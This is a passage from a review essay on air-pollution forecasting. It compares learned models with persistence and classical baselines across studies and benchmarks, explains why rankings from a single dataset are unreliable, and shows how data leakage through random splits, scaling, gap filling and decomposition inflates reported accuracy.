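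Whasphuttisit and Jitsakul recommend bidirectional recurrent networks rather than simpler models. These networks had significantly lower errors than the ordinary recurrent networks and XGBoost in the main test, but the recommendation is less secure than they suggest. When they retrained the networks on three earlier stretches of the record and averaged those errors with the main test's, the bidirectional plain recurrent network, which had ranked first in the main test, fell to seventh of twelve, and an ordinary GRU came second.

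Another weakness is how they filled gaps. Nearly a fifth of the PM2.5 values were missing, and they replaced each with the median of the readings within 12 hours on either side. Some inputs therefore contain information from after the forecast origin, although they describe the procedure as leakage-free. Persistence used the same filled record, so it's hard to say which models benefited.

The gains were larger at longer horizons. The random forest did best at six and twelve hours, with RMSEs 17.7% and 22.0% below persistence. Moving the last observed value towards the mean should alone reduce RMSE by roughly 12% and 15%, so about two-thirds of each gain comes from the weakness of persistence at those horizons.

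Whasphuttisit and Jitsakul report that no learned model beat repeating yesterday's value when forecasting 24 hours ahead. This supports simple models only if the RMSE of 6.232 they give for that forecast is correct, and their main results give 9.950 for the same forecast over the same months. The lower number is almost equal to the error of one-hour persistence, which suggests a mix-up. Against 9.950, the random forest's RMSE of 8.159 is an 18% improvement.

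### Yesterday's air quality in Los Angeles

A teaching example, Stanford's *Backtesting and Time Series Validation*, makes the same point with daily data. It uses a linear regression to predict each day's air quality index in Los Angeles County from the previous day's index, the averages of the previous three and seven days, and the day of the year. The model has an R² of 0.66, yet in use it can't beat a forecast that repeats the previous day's index.

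The 0.66 came from a random split. When the model was trained on 2021 and 2022 and tested on 2023, its MAE was 16.4 index points, against 16.1 for persistence, which uses yesterday's value as the forecast. But its R² was 0.686, against 0.662 for persistence, so its RMSE was about 3.6% lower. This is not surprising, because least-squares regression minimises squared errors. The result also fits the derivation, by which a persistence R² of 0.662 implies a correlation of 0.83 and a best possible R² of 0.69. The regression almost reached that limit.

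A later version of the chapter, Stanford's *Validation beyond the random split*, tries harder to beat yesterday's value by fitting a lasso, a form of linear regression that drops unhelpful inputs, to 13 past values and averages. Its MAE was 16.2, the same as for a regression on yesterday's index alone. Using the same week of the previous year instead gave 28.2. On monthly US retail sales, by contrast, repeating the same month of the previous year had an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.38 for a regression on recent months. A naive forecast is therefore a hard test only if it matches how the series behaves.

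All the Los Angeles models were linear, and none used weather data. Adding more lags did not improve forecasts of this series, but this does not show that boosted trees with a wind forecast would also fail to improve them.

### The forecasting competitions

The wider dispute predates most of the pollution studies. In *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) complained that papers on machine learning tested their models on only a few time series or even one, mostly at short horizons, and without simple benchmarks. They tried to replicate a paper that reported very accurate forecasts of stock prices, which are close to a random walk, but its authors never replied to them.

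They then ran their own test of eight statistical and ten machine-learning methods on 1,045 monthly series from an earlier competition. Over an 18-month horizon, the Theta method, a relative of exponential smoothing, had an average percentage error of 10.9%, compared with 12.1% for the best neural network and 12.8% for seasonally adjusted persistence. By MASE, the gap between Theta and the network was much smaller, 0.90 against 0.93. One month ahead, an LSTM had an error of 11.7%, against 8.6% for the adjusted persistence forecast.

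This result has little bearing on forecasts of hourly pollution, though it was once influential. Each network trained on one series of at most 108 monthly values, and the LSTM had only three inputs and six units. A station record has tens of thousands of hourly values, enough to fit a far larger model.

Results changed when competitors had many related series to learn from. In the M5 competition of 2020, 5,507 teams forecast 28 days of Walmart sales for 30,490 product-store combinations and their totals. *M5 accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022) reports that the winner averaged several boosted-tree models and had an error 22.4% below that of the best benchmark, which applied exponential smoothing to each product in each store and added up the results. Three of the next four entries also used boosted trees. *Selected Topics in Time Series Forecasting*, a later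 review, finds a definite trend of improving machine-learning forecasts across such competitions.

Defenders of simple models also cited the M5 results. Only 7.5% of the teams beat exponential smoothing, and fewer than half beat persistence. The top 50 teams improved on exponential smoothing by 40% for total sales but by only about 3% for individual products. In *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, Kolassa (2021) calculated that the winner was more accurate than exponential smoothing on just 58.5% of the series. He argued that beating a simple benchmark takes more than combining standard machine-learning tools. But he thought that Walmart's steady prices had made the task easier for exponential smoothing, and that the repeated success of boosted trees could not be luck alone.

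*The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition* (Ma and Fildes, 2021) tested whether the winning approach held up over time. Ma and Fildes ran two boosted-tree models, with inputs taken from the winner's, on five successive 28-day periods. For individual products in individual stores, both models beat separate linear regressions in every period, and the better one had errors 9 to 11% lower. But the regressions had no past sales among their inputs, so they were an undemanding benchmark. For total sales, each model ranked first of five methods in one period and last in another. Ma and Fildes called the final M5 rankings "somewhat of a lottery".

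The M5 competition is good evidence that boosted trees can beat simple methods when they train on thousands of related series. A study of one station has only one series. The closest match in M5 is the sales of a single product in a single store, where the gains over simple methods were small.

### DLinear and the transformers

*Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2022) raised a similar challenge to deep learning. It compared transformers designed for long horizons with three very simple models, which *QuLTSF* (2024), a later paper that builds on one of them, describes clearly. The first, called Linear, multiplies each past value in the window by a weight and adds the results, with separate weights for each hour of the forecast:

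$$\hat{y}_{t+h}=b_h+\sum_{i=0}^{L-1} w_{h,i}\,y_{t-i}$$

NLinear subtracts the window's last value before applying a linear layer and adds it back afterwards, so with every $w$ and $b$ at zero its forecast is the same as persistence. DLinear splits the window into a moving average and a remainder, applies a linear layer to each and adds the two outputs. A moving average is a weighted sum, so DLinear's forecast is still a linear function of past values. These models did better than the leading transformers of the time.

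The original paper claimed less for its models than some who cite it do. It presented them as a simple baseline and noted that a one-layer linear network has difficulty with change points, where a series suddenly starts to behave differently. Pollution series have many of these, for instance when a front clears the air within hours.

Later tests on air pollution are inconclusive. DLinear did poorly overall in Air Quality Arena, although it almost matched PatchTST, a newer transformer, on PM2.5. In Bangkok, PatchTST did worse than persistence one hour ahead, but Whasphuttisit and Jitsakul had split its 24-hour window into two 12-hour patches. This gave the attention mechanism only two inputs, which is hardly a fair test of a model designed for long windows. Six hours ahead, the same PatchTST beat persistence by 11%.

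DLinear is still useful in such a comparison. Unlike persistence, it can use a long history and fit a daily cycle, but it has no nonlinear terms. If a network given the same past values beats persistence but not DLinear, its advantage over persistence came from the longer history and did not require a network.

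## The case that one dataset cannot rank kinds of model

Supporters of learned models can cite a network's large lead over ARIMA in Beijing, while defenders of simple models can cite the much smaller lead over SARIMA in Bangkok. Sceptics of both camps say that each result describes one station, one pollutant, one period and one test procedure. A general claim about "deep learning" or "ARIMA" also covers stations the researchers never studied, so it needs a sample of datasets.

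A longer record from the same station does not solve this. Let $d_s$ be the percentage by which model A beats model B in a test at station $s$. It has three parts:

$$d_s = \delta + u_s + e_s$$

Here $\delta$ is A's average advantage over all the stations that the claim covers, $u_s$ is how far this station departs from that average, and $e_s$ is the error from testing on a limited period. More test data shrinks $e_s$ but does not change $u_s$. Suppose A is better by 2% on average and the station departures follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points. Then B is better at 34% of stations, so testing at one random station would give the wrong overall winner about a third of the time, even with unlimited data. With 25 unrelated stations, the standard deviation of the average departure falls to 1 point and the chance of picking the wrong winner falls to about 2%. Stations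 in the same city share weather and sources, so 25 of them would help much less.

A win on one dataset cannot show that a model is better, because one of two equally good models will still win on any given dataset. A model chosen in advance would have to win on five out of five unrelated datasets before luck became an unlikely explanation, since it would have a 1 in 32 chance of doing so if the two models were equally good.

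### Choosing which datasets to report

Researchers who use several datasets can still mislead themselves or their readers by which ones they choose. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) shows this with a deliberately pointless method for classifying time series, which throws away the first quarter of every series before comparing them. The method clearly beat the baseline on all twenty datasets that the researchers chose to report, but it was no improvement on the full archive. A reader who saw only those twenty could not have known whether the researchers chose them before or after seeing the results.

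*There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2025) investigated why so many papers reported that their new model was the best. PatchTST's paper had reported the lowest squared error in 87.5% of its comparisons, and the paper on TimeXer, a later transformer, reported 85.7%. Brigato and colleagues tested both models, along with DLinear and two other recent networks, iTransformer and TimeMixer, on 14 datasets from energy, economics, transport, health and the environment. The forecasts ran from 96 to 720 steps ahead. Each model had up to 40 trials per search to find good settings, then three final runs from different random starts. In all, they trained more than 3,500 networks.

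No model dominated. Five equally good models would each have an average rank of 3 over many datasets. The actual average ranks, by mean squared error over the three runs, ranged from 2.93 (shared by three models) to 3.21 (DLinear).

Their published scores also show that a researcher could give any of the five models the best average rank by choosing which four of the 14 datasets to report. The table gives one such choice for each model, with models ranked by the squared error of their best runs. The ETT files are records from electricity transformers, and MotorImagery and TDBrain are brain recordings.

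| Model | Four datasets that favour it | Its average rank | Next best model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | ETTm2, Australian rainfall, benzene, KDD Cup 2018 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| PatchTST | ETTh1, ETTm1, pedestrian counts, Beijing air | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| iTransformer | ETTh1, exchange rates, MotorImagery, Beijing air | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| TimeMixer | ETTh2, benzene, pedestrian counts, KDD Cup 2018 | 1.50 | 2.75 |
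| TimeXer | Weather, exchange rates, TDBrain, KDD Cup 2018 | 1.50 | 3.13 |

Four datasets would look like a respectable test in most papers on air pollution, which often have one.

Averages over many datasets can also depend heavily on a single dataset or horizon. iTransformer's mean squared error over all 14 datasets was 0.57, against 0.71 for the next model, TimeXer. Nearly all of that lead came from MotorImagery. Without it, iTransformer scored 0.48 and the other models 0.49 to 0.51, excluding TimeMixer, some of whose runs had failed to converge. In a smaller test on six datasets, Brigato and colleagues dropped one of the four horizons at a time and got three different winners. DLinear came first of four models when they dropped the 336-step horizon and last when they dropped any other. This difference comes mainly from the exchange-rate file, on which DLinear's squared error was 2.21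 at 336 days but only 0.57 at 720. An error that falls so much as the horizon doubles is probably an accident of the test period. The whole file covers only about ten stretches of 720 days.

Three of the datasets contain air-quality data, and the order of the models nearly reverses between two of them, the Beijing file and KDD Cup 2018. On the Beijing file, judged by each model's best run, iTransformer came first and DLinear last, with a squared error only 1.8% higher. On KDD Cup 2018, which *AirQualityBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes as a widely used regional benchmark, DLinear came first and iTransformer last, with an error 9.6% higher. On the benzene file, TimeMixer came first and TimeXer last. The ranking is unsteady even within the Beijing file, where PatchTST was second by its best run but last by the average of its three runs, because at least one run at the 96-hour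 horizon did very badly.

Brigato and colleagues then checked whether the differences in rank could be chance. They added a sixth model, iPatch, which they had built by combining iTransformer and PatchTST, and applied the Friedman test. For $k$ models on $N$ datasets, with $R_j$ the average rank of model $j$, its statistic is

$$Q = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\sum_{j}\left(R_j-\frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2$$

If all the models had the same average rank, that rank would be $(k+1)/2$ and $Q$ would be zero. The six averages lay between 3.07 and 3.71, giving a $Q$ of 1.14 and a p-value of 0.95. Equally good models would produce differences at least this large 95% of the time.

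There is better evidence for the narrower claim that iPatch improves on iTransformer, which it beat on 11 of the 14 datasets. Brigato and colleagues call this significant, with a p-value of 0.05. It is borderline, since two equally good models would split 11 to 3 or more unevenly about 5.7% of the time. The six models also make 15 pairs, so roughly one such split would be expected even if all were equally good. The result still deserves some weight because iTransformer is the one model iPatch was built to improve.

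These results are strong evidence that small choices can change the winner among recent networks, but weaker evidence about how networks compare with ARIMA, because the test included no classical model, tree-based model or persistence forecast. Its horizons were also long, at 96 to 720 steps, which is four to thirty days for hourly pollution data. On KDD Cup 2018, the squared errors were all close to 1. If the data were standardised, as is usual in this benchmark, a constant forecast of the mean would score about the same, so the ranking may compare models with little skill. The published tables also contain at least one copying error, in the scores for electricity use, but none of the choices in the table above depends on that dataset.

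A later version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026), extends the test to eight models and about 5,000 networks and reaches the same conclusion. The word "supervised" in the new title limits the claim to models trained on the dataset in question, so the claim does not cover zero-shot forecasts by pretrained models.

### Air Quality Arena by country and pollutant

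Air Quality Arena allows the same check on pollution data at 24 hours, the horizon agencies care about. The table gives its main scores by country, with the seasonal naive forecast again set to 1. The first four models are pretrained and the next four are locally trained.

| Model | UK | China | India | Germany | France | US | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionTS++ | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.807 | 0.764 | 0.760 | 0.775 | 0.819 |
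| TiRex | 0.758 | 0.776 | 0.808 | 0.767 | 0.764 | 0.778 | 0.829 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.759 | 0.774 | 0.811 | 0.767 | 0.764 | 0.780 | 0.829 |
| Kairos | 0.872 | 1.006 | 1.258 | 0.939 | 0.947 | 0.998 | 1.112 |
| PatchTST | 0.761 | 0.787 | 1.054 | 0.818 | 0.780 | 0.801 | 0.840 |
| DLinear | 0.787 | 0.824 | 1.144 | 1.087 | 0.797 | 0.856 | 0.868 |
| DeepAR | 0.786 | 0.843 | 1.352 | 0.858 | 0.841 | 0.893 | 0.888 |
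| LightGBM | 0.827 | 0.860 | 0.999 | 1.337 | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.874 |
| AutoETS | 0.871 | 0.887 | 0.907 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.907 | 0.933 |

A researcher who had only the Indian data would conclude that exponential smoothing (AutoETS) beats all four locally trained models, but in five of the other six countries all four beat it. In India, PatchTST and DLinear did worse than repeating yesterday's values, even though they were trained on Indian data. Bharadwaj and colleagues take this as a sign that Indian pollution is harder to forecast.

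The errors in µg/m³ do not support that reading. By MAE, PatchTST and DLinear beat the seasonal naive forecast on all six Indian pollutants, and all four trained models beat AutoETS on all six. On PM10, PatchTST's scaled error was 38% higher than the seasonal naive forecast's, but its MAE was 23% lower. A near-zero divisor at some stations probably inflated the scaled error, as with sulphur dioxide.

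Sulphur dioxide is also the only pollutant on which DLinear and LightGBM did worse than the seasonal naive forecast overall, with scores of 1.035 and 1.033. Without the German stations, both models would have beaten it, with scores of 0.91 and 0.86. By MAE, both models beat the seasonal naive forecast in all seven countries.

So the most striking reversals in this benchmark come mostly from the error measure, but some smaller ones remain when error is measured in µg/m³. On PM2.5, LightGBM's MAE was 9% lower than AutoETS's at the US stations and 4% higher at the German ones. On ozone, the recurrent network DeepAR had an MAE 23% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's in the UK but slightly higher in France (16.0 against 15.7 µg/m³). A French study and a British one could therefore reach different conclusions about recurrent networks without either having made a mistake.

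The same benchmark contains the best evidence against the sceptics. VisionTS++ came first in all seven countries, and TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 took the next two places in each, swapping order only in China. If these three models were equally good and the countries' networks were unrelated, the same model would come first everywhere about once in 729 times. Bharadwaj and colleagues also found a steady pattern by pollutant, with VisionTS++ ahead on four and TiRex ahead on ozone and sulphur dioxide. Some rankings evidently carry over across countries. But the gaps between the leaders are tiny. In India, VisionTS++ beat TiRex by 0.1%, a difference too small for any agency to notice.

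Ten of the eleven pretrained models beat AutoETS in every country, while the other, Kairos, lost to it in every country. A study that had picked Kairos to represent pretrained models would therefore have reached the wrong conclusion about the group, however many stations it covered. To support a claim about a kind of model, a study needs to test several models of that kind on several datasets.

The country scores are less reliable than the number of stations suggests. Each pollutant counts equally within a country, however few stations measure it. The British carbon monoxide score comes from a single station, and Mexico has only six stations for PM2.5. Bharadwaj and colleagues also left out 53 of the 212 US stations for sulphur dioxide and 20 of the 75 German ones, because the scaled errors at those stations were extreme.

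Xu and colleagues' AirQualityBench is another large test, with 3,720 stations worldwide and twelve neural networks that use readings from neighbouring stations. Six hours ahead, the network D2STGNN had the lowest MAE on PM2.5, PM10, nitrogen dioxide and ozone, while a transformer called STTN had the lowest on sulphur dioxide and carbon monoxide. The model with the best overall score changed with the horizon, from D2STGNN at 6 hours to STTN at 12 and 18 and GWN, a convolutional network, at 24. D2STGNN's lead at 6 hours was only 0.02, less than the variation between its training runs. The overall scores also mix pollutants measured in different units, and Xu and colleagues advise against interpreting them as physical errors, so the results for each pollutant are safer evidence.

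### What a single station can and cannot settle

Researchers who study one station can reasonably reply that a city agency has to choose a model for its own station and gains nothing from one that is better on average elsewhere. The agency wants to know $\delta + u_s$ for its station, not just the average $\delta$. For PM2.5, a German agency that chose LightGBM over AutoETS because of LightGBM's success in the United States would probably have got worse forecasts. Brigato and colleagues accept that some models may be consistently best on particular datasets, but deny that such successes justify a general claim.

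A researcher can also check a single record far more thoroughly than a large collection, by looking at every spike, asking the operator about a flat stretch of readings, and rerunning a baseline that looks suspiciously bad. Whasphuttisit and Jitsakul, for example, caught their own mistake with ARIMA in Bangkok. Nobody can inspect the 14,139 series in Air Quality Arena that closely. AirQualityBench keeps each provider's original units, which differ for carbon monoxide, and Xu and colleagues leave a station-by-station audit of units to a future release. A large collection reduces the effect of accidents at individual stations, but adding stations does not remove a processing error that affects all of them.

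One station is also enough to refute a universal claim. A careful test at one station where transformers fail to beat persistence disproves the claim that they always do, but it doesn't show how often they fail.

To answer the local question, a study needs data on the pollutant at the station concerned, forecasts at the horizon the agency uses, and enough separate test periods to cover the conditions the agency expects. It should include every model the agency could realistically run. The conclusion should name the station and the period, as in "for next-day PM2.5 at this station in 2025, boosted trees had the lowest error". Even that result may not hold later, because new traffic rules or a replacement instrument can change the ranking at the same station.

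A study that ranks kinds of model in general should first define which stations its claim covers, such as urban stations in Europe. The sample of those stations should be chosen before anyone sees the results and should span different climates and pollution levels. The study should test several models of each kind under one protocol. It should report how often each kind forecasts best and by how much, because a kind that is better on average can still be worse at a third of the stations.

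Even a broad sample of datasets has two limits. First, if researchers keep developing models on the same public files, the models may become good at those files in particular. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) warns that improving benchmark scores can replace better forecasting as the aim of the research. The Beijing files are an obvious risk because so many pollution studies have used them. Second, two networks usually differ in many ways besides their basic design, such as how they scale their inputs. *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* argues that comparisons overlook such differences and so fail to identify what makes one model better. The fix is to change one component at a time rather than to add datasets, and that is often easier to do carefully on one dataset.

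An agency with a short local test does not have to choose between the two kinds of evidence. If the departures $u_s$ have variance $\tau^2$ and the local test error $e_s$ has variance $\sigma^2$, both roughly normal, the best estimate of A's true advantage at the station is

$$w\,d_s + (1-w)\,\delta, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

Suppose A is 2% better on average across similar stations but did 6% worse in the local test, and both standard deviations are 5 points. Then $w$ is one half and the estimate is −2%, meaning A is expected to do 2% worse than B. The agency should still choose B, but expect a gain of about 2% rather than the 6% in its own test. Several years of local tests would shrink $\sigma$ and give the local result more weight, but with only a few weeks of data the agency would do better to rely mainly on results from other stations.

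## Keeping test data out of training

Leakage may be one cause of the network's implausibly large lead over ARIMA in Beijing. Leakage means training a model or making a forecast with information that nobody would have had at the forecast origin. The Beijing researchers split their record by date, which rules out the crudest form of leakage, but there are several other forms.

Leakage lowers the test error without making the model better in use, and it helps some models more than others. Persistence has no parameters, so it gains nothing when test values enter the training data. A SARIMA model with two coefficients can memorise little of those values, but boosted trees and networks can memorise much more, so leakage tends to favour them.

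In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reviews that found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, none of which is air-pollution forecasting. These counts are lower bounds, because most reviewers read the papers but not the code. They also can't be used to estimate how common leakage is, because Kapoor and Narayanan searched for reviews that reported errors.

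Kapoor and Narayanan's own case study bears more directly on which models forecast better. Several papers had reported that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a simple linear method. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in all of those papers. After they corrected it, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression.

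### Random splits

If a random split puts 80% of the hours into training, a test hour has at least one of its two neighbouring hours in the training set 96% of the time, and both 64% of the time. Suppose a tree model has to predict PM2.5 at 2 p.m. on a smoggy January day, and its training rows include 1 p.m. and 3 p.m. on the same day, with nearly the same humidity, pressure and recent readings. The tree is likely to put all three hours in one group and predict the average of the two training hours, which is interpolation and much easier than forecasting.

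The artificial series from the discussion of persistence shows how much easier. With a correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring hours and a standard deviation of 20 µg/m³, the best forecast from past values has an RMSE of 6.24 µg/m³. Someone who also knew the following hour could do better:

$$\text{RMSE}_{\text{both neighbours}}=\frac{\text{RMSE}_{\text{best forecast}}}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}=\frac{6.24}{\sqrt{1.9025}}=4.53$$

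That is a reduction of more than a quarter, but the best forecast without leakage improves on persistence by only 1.3%. A model approaches this limit only if it is flexible enough to memorize individual hours. Stanford's linear regression for Los Angeles was not flexible enough, and its R² was no higher on a random split (0.66) than on a later year (0.686). A random split can therefore inflate the scores of trees and networks while leaving the linear baseline's score about right.

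The remedy is to split the data chronologically, and if a model trains on several stations, the cut must fall on the same date at all of them. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that one series can otherwise contain information about another's future. For example, if smog covers a whole region in January 2025, a model trained on that month's data from one station has already been trained on the episode it is supposed to forecast at the next.

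### Windows cut before the split

Many learned models train on windows of the record, such as 24 hours of inputs followed by 24 hours of targets. Shuffling overlapping windows before the split makes the leak worse. Windows that start an hour apart share 23 of their 24 target hours, so almost every value in the test set is also a training target.

With a chronological split, it matters much less whether the researcher cuts the series into windows before or after splitting it. Only training windows whose targets run past the boundary leak test data. With a 24-hour horizon there are 23 of these, and the researcher should drop them. Test windows whose inputs reach back into the training period are harmless, because a forecaster would have had those readings.

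Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured the effect with an LSTM on 1,462 daily temperatures from 2013 to 2017. In the leaky version, they cut the windows before splitting the data. In the clean version, they split the data first and then cut windows within each part. They compared the two versions using two simple chronological splits and ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the record into ten blocks and tests on each after training on the other nine. The table shows how much lower the RMSE was in the leaky version.

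| Input window | Forecast | 80/20 split | 70/10/20 split | Ten-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1 day ahead | 0.2% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| 7 days | 1 day ahead | 2.3% | 2.8% | 7.2% |
| 3 days | 1 day ahead | 0.2% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| 10 days | 2 days ahead | −2.5% | 1.6% | 19.3% |
| 10 days | 3 days ahead | 2.6% | 5.0% | 20.5% |

The small effects under simple splits are what one would expect, since few windows cross a single boundary. Ten-fold validation has many more boundaries.

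The two largest figures are less reliable. At two days ahead, the clean ten-fold RMSE exceeded the leaky one by 0.40, but its standard deviation between runs was 0.47. The leaky ten-fold RMSE also fell from 1.86 at one day ahead to 1.68 at two, although forecasting two days ahead is harder. The clean ten-fold version is only partly clean, because it keeps windows from crossing the edges of blocks but still trains the LSTM on later data for nine of the ten test blocks. The table therefore leaves out any advantage the LSTM gets from training on later data. Hourly pollution may also behave differently from daily temperature, which follows a strong yearly cycle.

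### Scaling and choosing inputs on the whole record

Networks train more easily when their inputs have similar ranges, so researchers usually rescale the data first. Gao, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning*, used the common formula

$$x_{\text{scaled}}=\frac{x-x_{\min}}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}$$

with the minimum and maximum of the training set. Taking them from the whole record instead lets in a fact about the future. Suppose PM2.5 ranges from 0 to 300 µg/m³ in the training years and reaches 500 in the test year. If the network's output cannot exceed 1, honest scaling limits its forecasts to 300, but scaling by the whole record lets it forecast up to 500.

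In most comparisons this leak is probably small. Rescaling an input does not affect a decision tree, because the tree uses only the order of the values, and ordinary linear regression gives the same forecasts on any scale. Still, the leak is easy to avoid, so there is no good reason to leave it in.

Choosing inputs using the whole record can do more harm. A researcher may start with hundreds of candidates (lags, rolling averages, weather readings at several heights) and keep those that correlate best with the target. With 200 irrelevant candidates and 100 independent days, the largest correlation will be about 0.3 by luck alone. If those days include the test period, the chosen input will seem to predict that period too. Hourly records have far more rows, but a winter may have only a dozen or so smog episodes, and the number of episodes limits how much can be learned from the rows. Researchers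 therefore have to choose inputs using only the training period.

Some inputs cover the right period but arrive too late. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of a day-ahead model that uses averages over the whole current day, so it can't be run before midnight. If the staff who need the forecast work nine to five, they first see it on the day it was meant to predict.

### Gaps filled from both sides

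Suppose a monitor reads 40 µg/m³ at 8:00, fails for two hours, and reads 100 at 11:00. The task at 10:00 is to forecast the 11:00 value.

| Hour | Measured | Straight line across the gap | Last value carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 9:00 | missing | 60 | 40 |
| 10:00 | missing | 80 | 40 |
| 11:00 | 100 | (target) | (target) |

The straight line depends on the reading of 100, so the filled values contain information about the reading being forecast. Persistence forecasts 80 from them and is wrong by 20, whereas without the filled values its error would have been 60. A linear model that adds the latest change to the latest value forecasts 80 + 20 = 100, which is correct. This form of leakage helps even the naive forecast, but a model that can learn the slope of the line benefits more.

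One of the civil-war papers that Kapoor and Narayanan corrected filled in missing values for the training and test data together. The median filling in the Bangkok comparison had the same weakness.

To avoid leaking future data, researchers should fill gaps using only readings from before the forecast origin, such as the last available value or the value from the same hour the day before. An extra input can mark which values are filled. Researchers should also leave filled hours out of the scoring, because a model that matches a straight line drawn across a gap has only reproduced the filling method. Using readings from both sides of a gap well inside the training period doesn't leak test data, but it trains the model on smoother inputs than it will get in use, so its forecasts may be less accurate.

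### Decomposing the whole record

Many pollution papers split the record into slow and fast components, forecast each one and add up the forecasts. *A Novel Hybrid Framework for Hourly PM2.5 Concentration Forecasting Using CEEMDAN* (2020) splits hourly PM2.5 in Beijing into fifteen oscillating components and a residue. The method is attractive because the components are easier to forecast than the original series. If the decomposition includes the test hours, however, they are easier partly because each component value already contains some information about later hours.

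A centred moving average, the simplest decomposition, shows how this happens. Take four hourly readings of 40, 42, 44 and 80, with the forecast origin at the third hour. Over the whole record, the three-hour average centred on the third hour is

$$\frac{42+44+80}{3}=55.3$$

A model that receives this average along with the last two readings can recover the future value exactly, as 3 × 55.33 − 42 − 44 = 80. A linear regression would easily find that rule. In a real forecast, the fourth reading is not yet available, so the forecaster must substitute another value. Repeating the latest reading gives an average of (42 + 44 + 44)/3 = 43.3, which contains no information about the jump.

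Wavelet methods use longer and more complicated weights, with the same result. Nikseresht, in *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning*, proves it for the empirical wavelet transform, in which each component is a weighted sum of the original series $s$:

$$s_m(t)=\sum_{\tau} g_m(\tau)\,s(t-\tau),\qquad g_m(\tau)=g_m(-\tau)$$

The weights are symmetrical, so a reading three hours after $t$ counts as much as one three hours before it. In *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning*, Niyogi (2023) shows this effect by decomposing the Indian monsoon rainfall record from 1871 to 1901, then to 1902, then to 1903. Each added year changed the component values for the years before it.

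Gao and colleagues say that most forecasting studies that use decomposition do it improperly. Some researchers have tried to fix this by splitting the record first, then decomposing the training and test parts separately. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out in *VMDNet* that this still leaks future data. If the whole test year is decomposed at once, an input from March contains information from later in March.

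The remedy is to repeat the decomposition at every forecast origin, using only the data up to that point. Feng and colleagues decompose each input window separately. Gao and colleagues decompose a longer stretch of the past and pass only its most recent values to the model. Niyogi keeps only the newest value from each successive decomposition, so later data never revise the component series. Like the method of Feng and colleagues, DLinear is safe because it computes its moving average within the input window.

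Repeating the decomposition takes little time. Feng and colleagues needed about 1.7 milliseconds per window on their hardware, or about 15 seconds for a year of hourly origins. The bigger drawback is that components from short windows separate poorly and can change character from one window to the next.

Without the leak, decomposition seems to help only modestly. In Feng and colleagues' tests on electricity demand, it lowered the mean squared error from 0.249 to 0.231, a reduction of about 4% in RMSE. Nikseresht found reductions of 3 to 11% for monthly tourist arrivals. If a pollution study reports that decomposition halved its error, leakage is the first thing to check.

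A paper's code may not follow the leak-free procedure that the paper describes. Niyogi reports walk-forward forecasts that explain 95% of the variance of a rainfall series that has almost no autocorrelation. Nikseresht's one-month forecasts were off by 0.3 to 0.7% on average, whereas an earlier study's forecasts of arrivals from mainland China, over a different test period, were off by 16%. Both results may be genuine, but they are good enough that someone else should run the code before others rely on them.

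### Duplicate stations in Bangladesh

A dataset may contain the same series under two names. If one copy goes into the training set and the other into the test set, the model is tested on data it was trained on. *CAFE-AQI* (Islam, Jany and colleagues, 2026) reported an unusually clear case.

Islam and colleagues started from a public file of 3,193,198 hourly records for 103 Bangladeshi cities, covering the air quality index and several pollutants from 2000 to November 2025. Only two of the cities had any data before 4 August 2022, so they used the period after that date. They found no duplicate rows. They then calculated each city's series of daily maximum index values and compared the series by their hashes, short codes that match when two inputs are identical. The 103 cities had only 61 distinct series. Thirty-three of these were unique to one city, and groups of two to four cities shared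 the other 28. Islam and colleagues call the records estimates, because nothing in the file's documentation shows that every row came from a physical monitor.

Their boosted-tree model predicts the next day's maximum index from the current day's index and pollutants, recent history and data from the five nearest cities. They trained it on August 2022 to December 2023, used 2024 to set warning thresholds and prediction intervals, and tested it on 1 January to 23 November 2025. They weighted each city-day by the inverse of the number of cities sharing its series, so a series shared by four cities had no more influence than a series from one. The errors are in index points.

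| Model | MAE, 2025 |
|---|---|
| CAFE-AQI (boosted trees, all inputs) | 9.76 |
| XGBoost | 10.29 |
| Extra Trees (an average of many randomised trees) | 10.46 |
| Persistence | 13.39 |
| Ridge regression (linear, with shrunken coefficients) | 15.29 |
| Same day last week | 29.12 |

The boosted trees had a 27% lower error than persistence and beat it on all 61 series. Because the test guarded against the obvious leaks, this is good evidence for learned models. Beating the ridge regression is less convincing, because that model did worse than persistence even though its inputs included the current day's maximum. Either it fitted poorly or the relations it had learned changed between 2023 and 2025.

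The trees' advantage was smaller at predicting unhealthy days, those with an index of 151 or more. The tree model's F₁ score, which combines the share of warnings that were right with the share of unhealthy days caught, was 0.908, compared with 0.901 for logistic regression and 0.868 for persistence. None of the models had weather data. The inputs include statistics for the whole current day, so the forecast cannot be made before midnight.

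Islam and colleagues then repeated the test with a random split of city-days, which they label invalid. The MAE fell to 6.15, 37% below the MAE from the valid test. This would have looked like a 54% improvement over the persistence error of 13.39, twice the real improvement.

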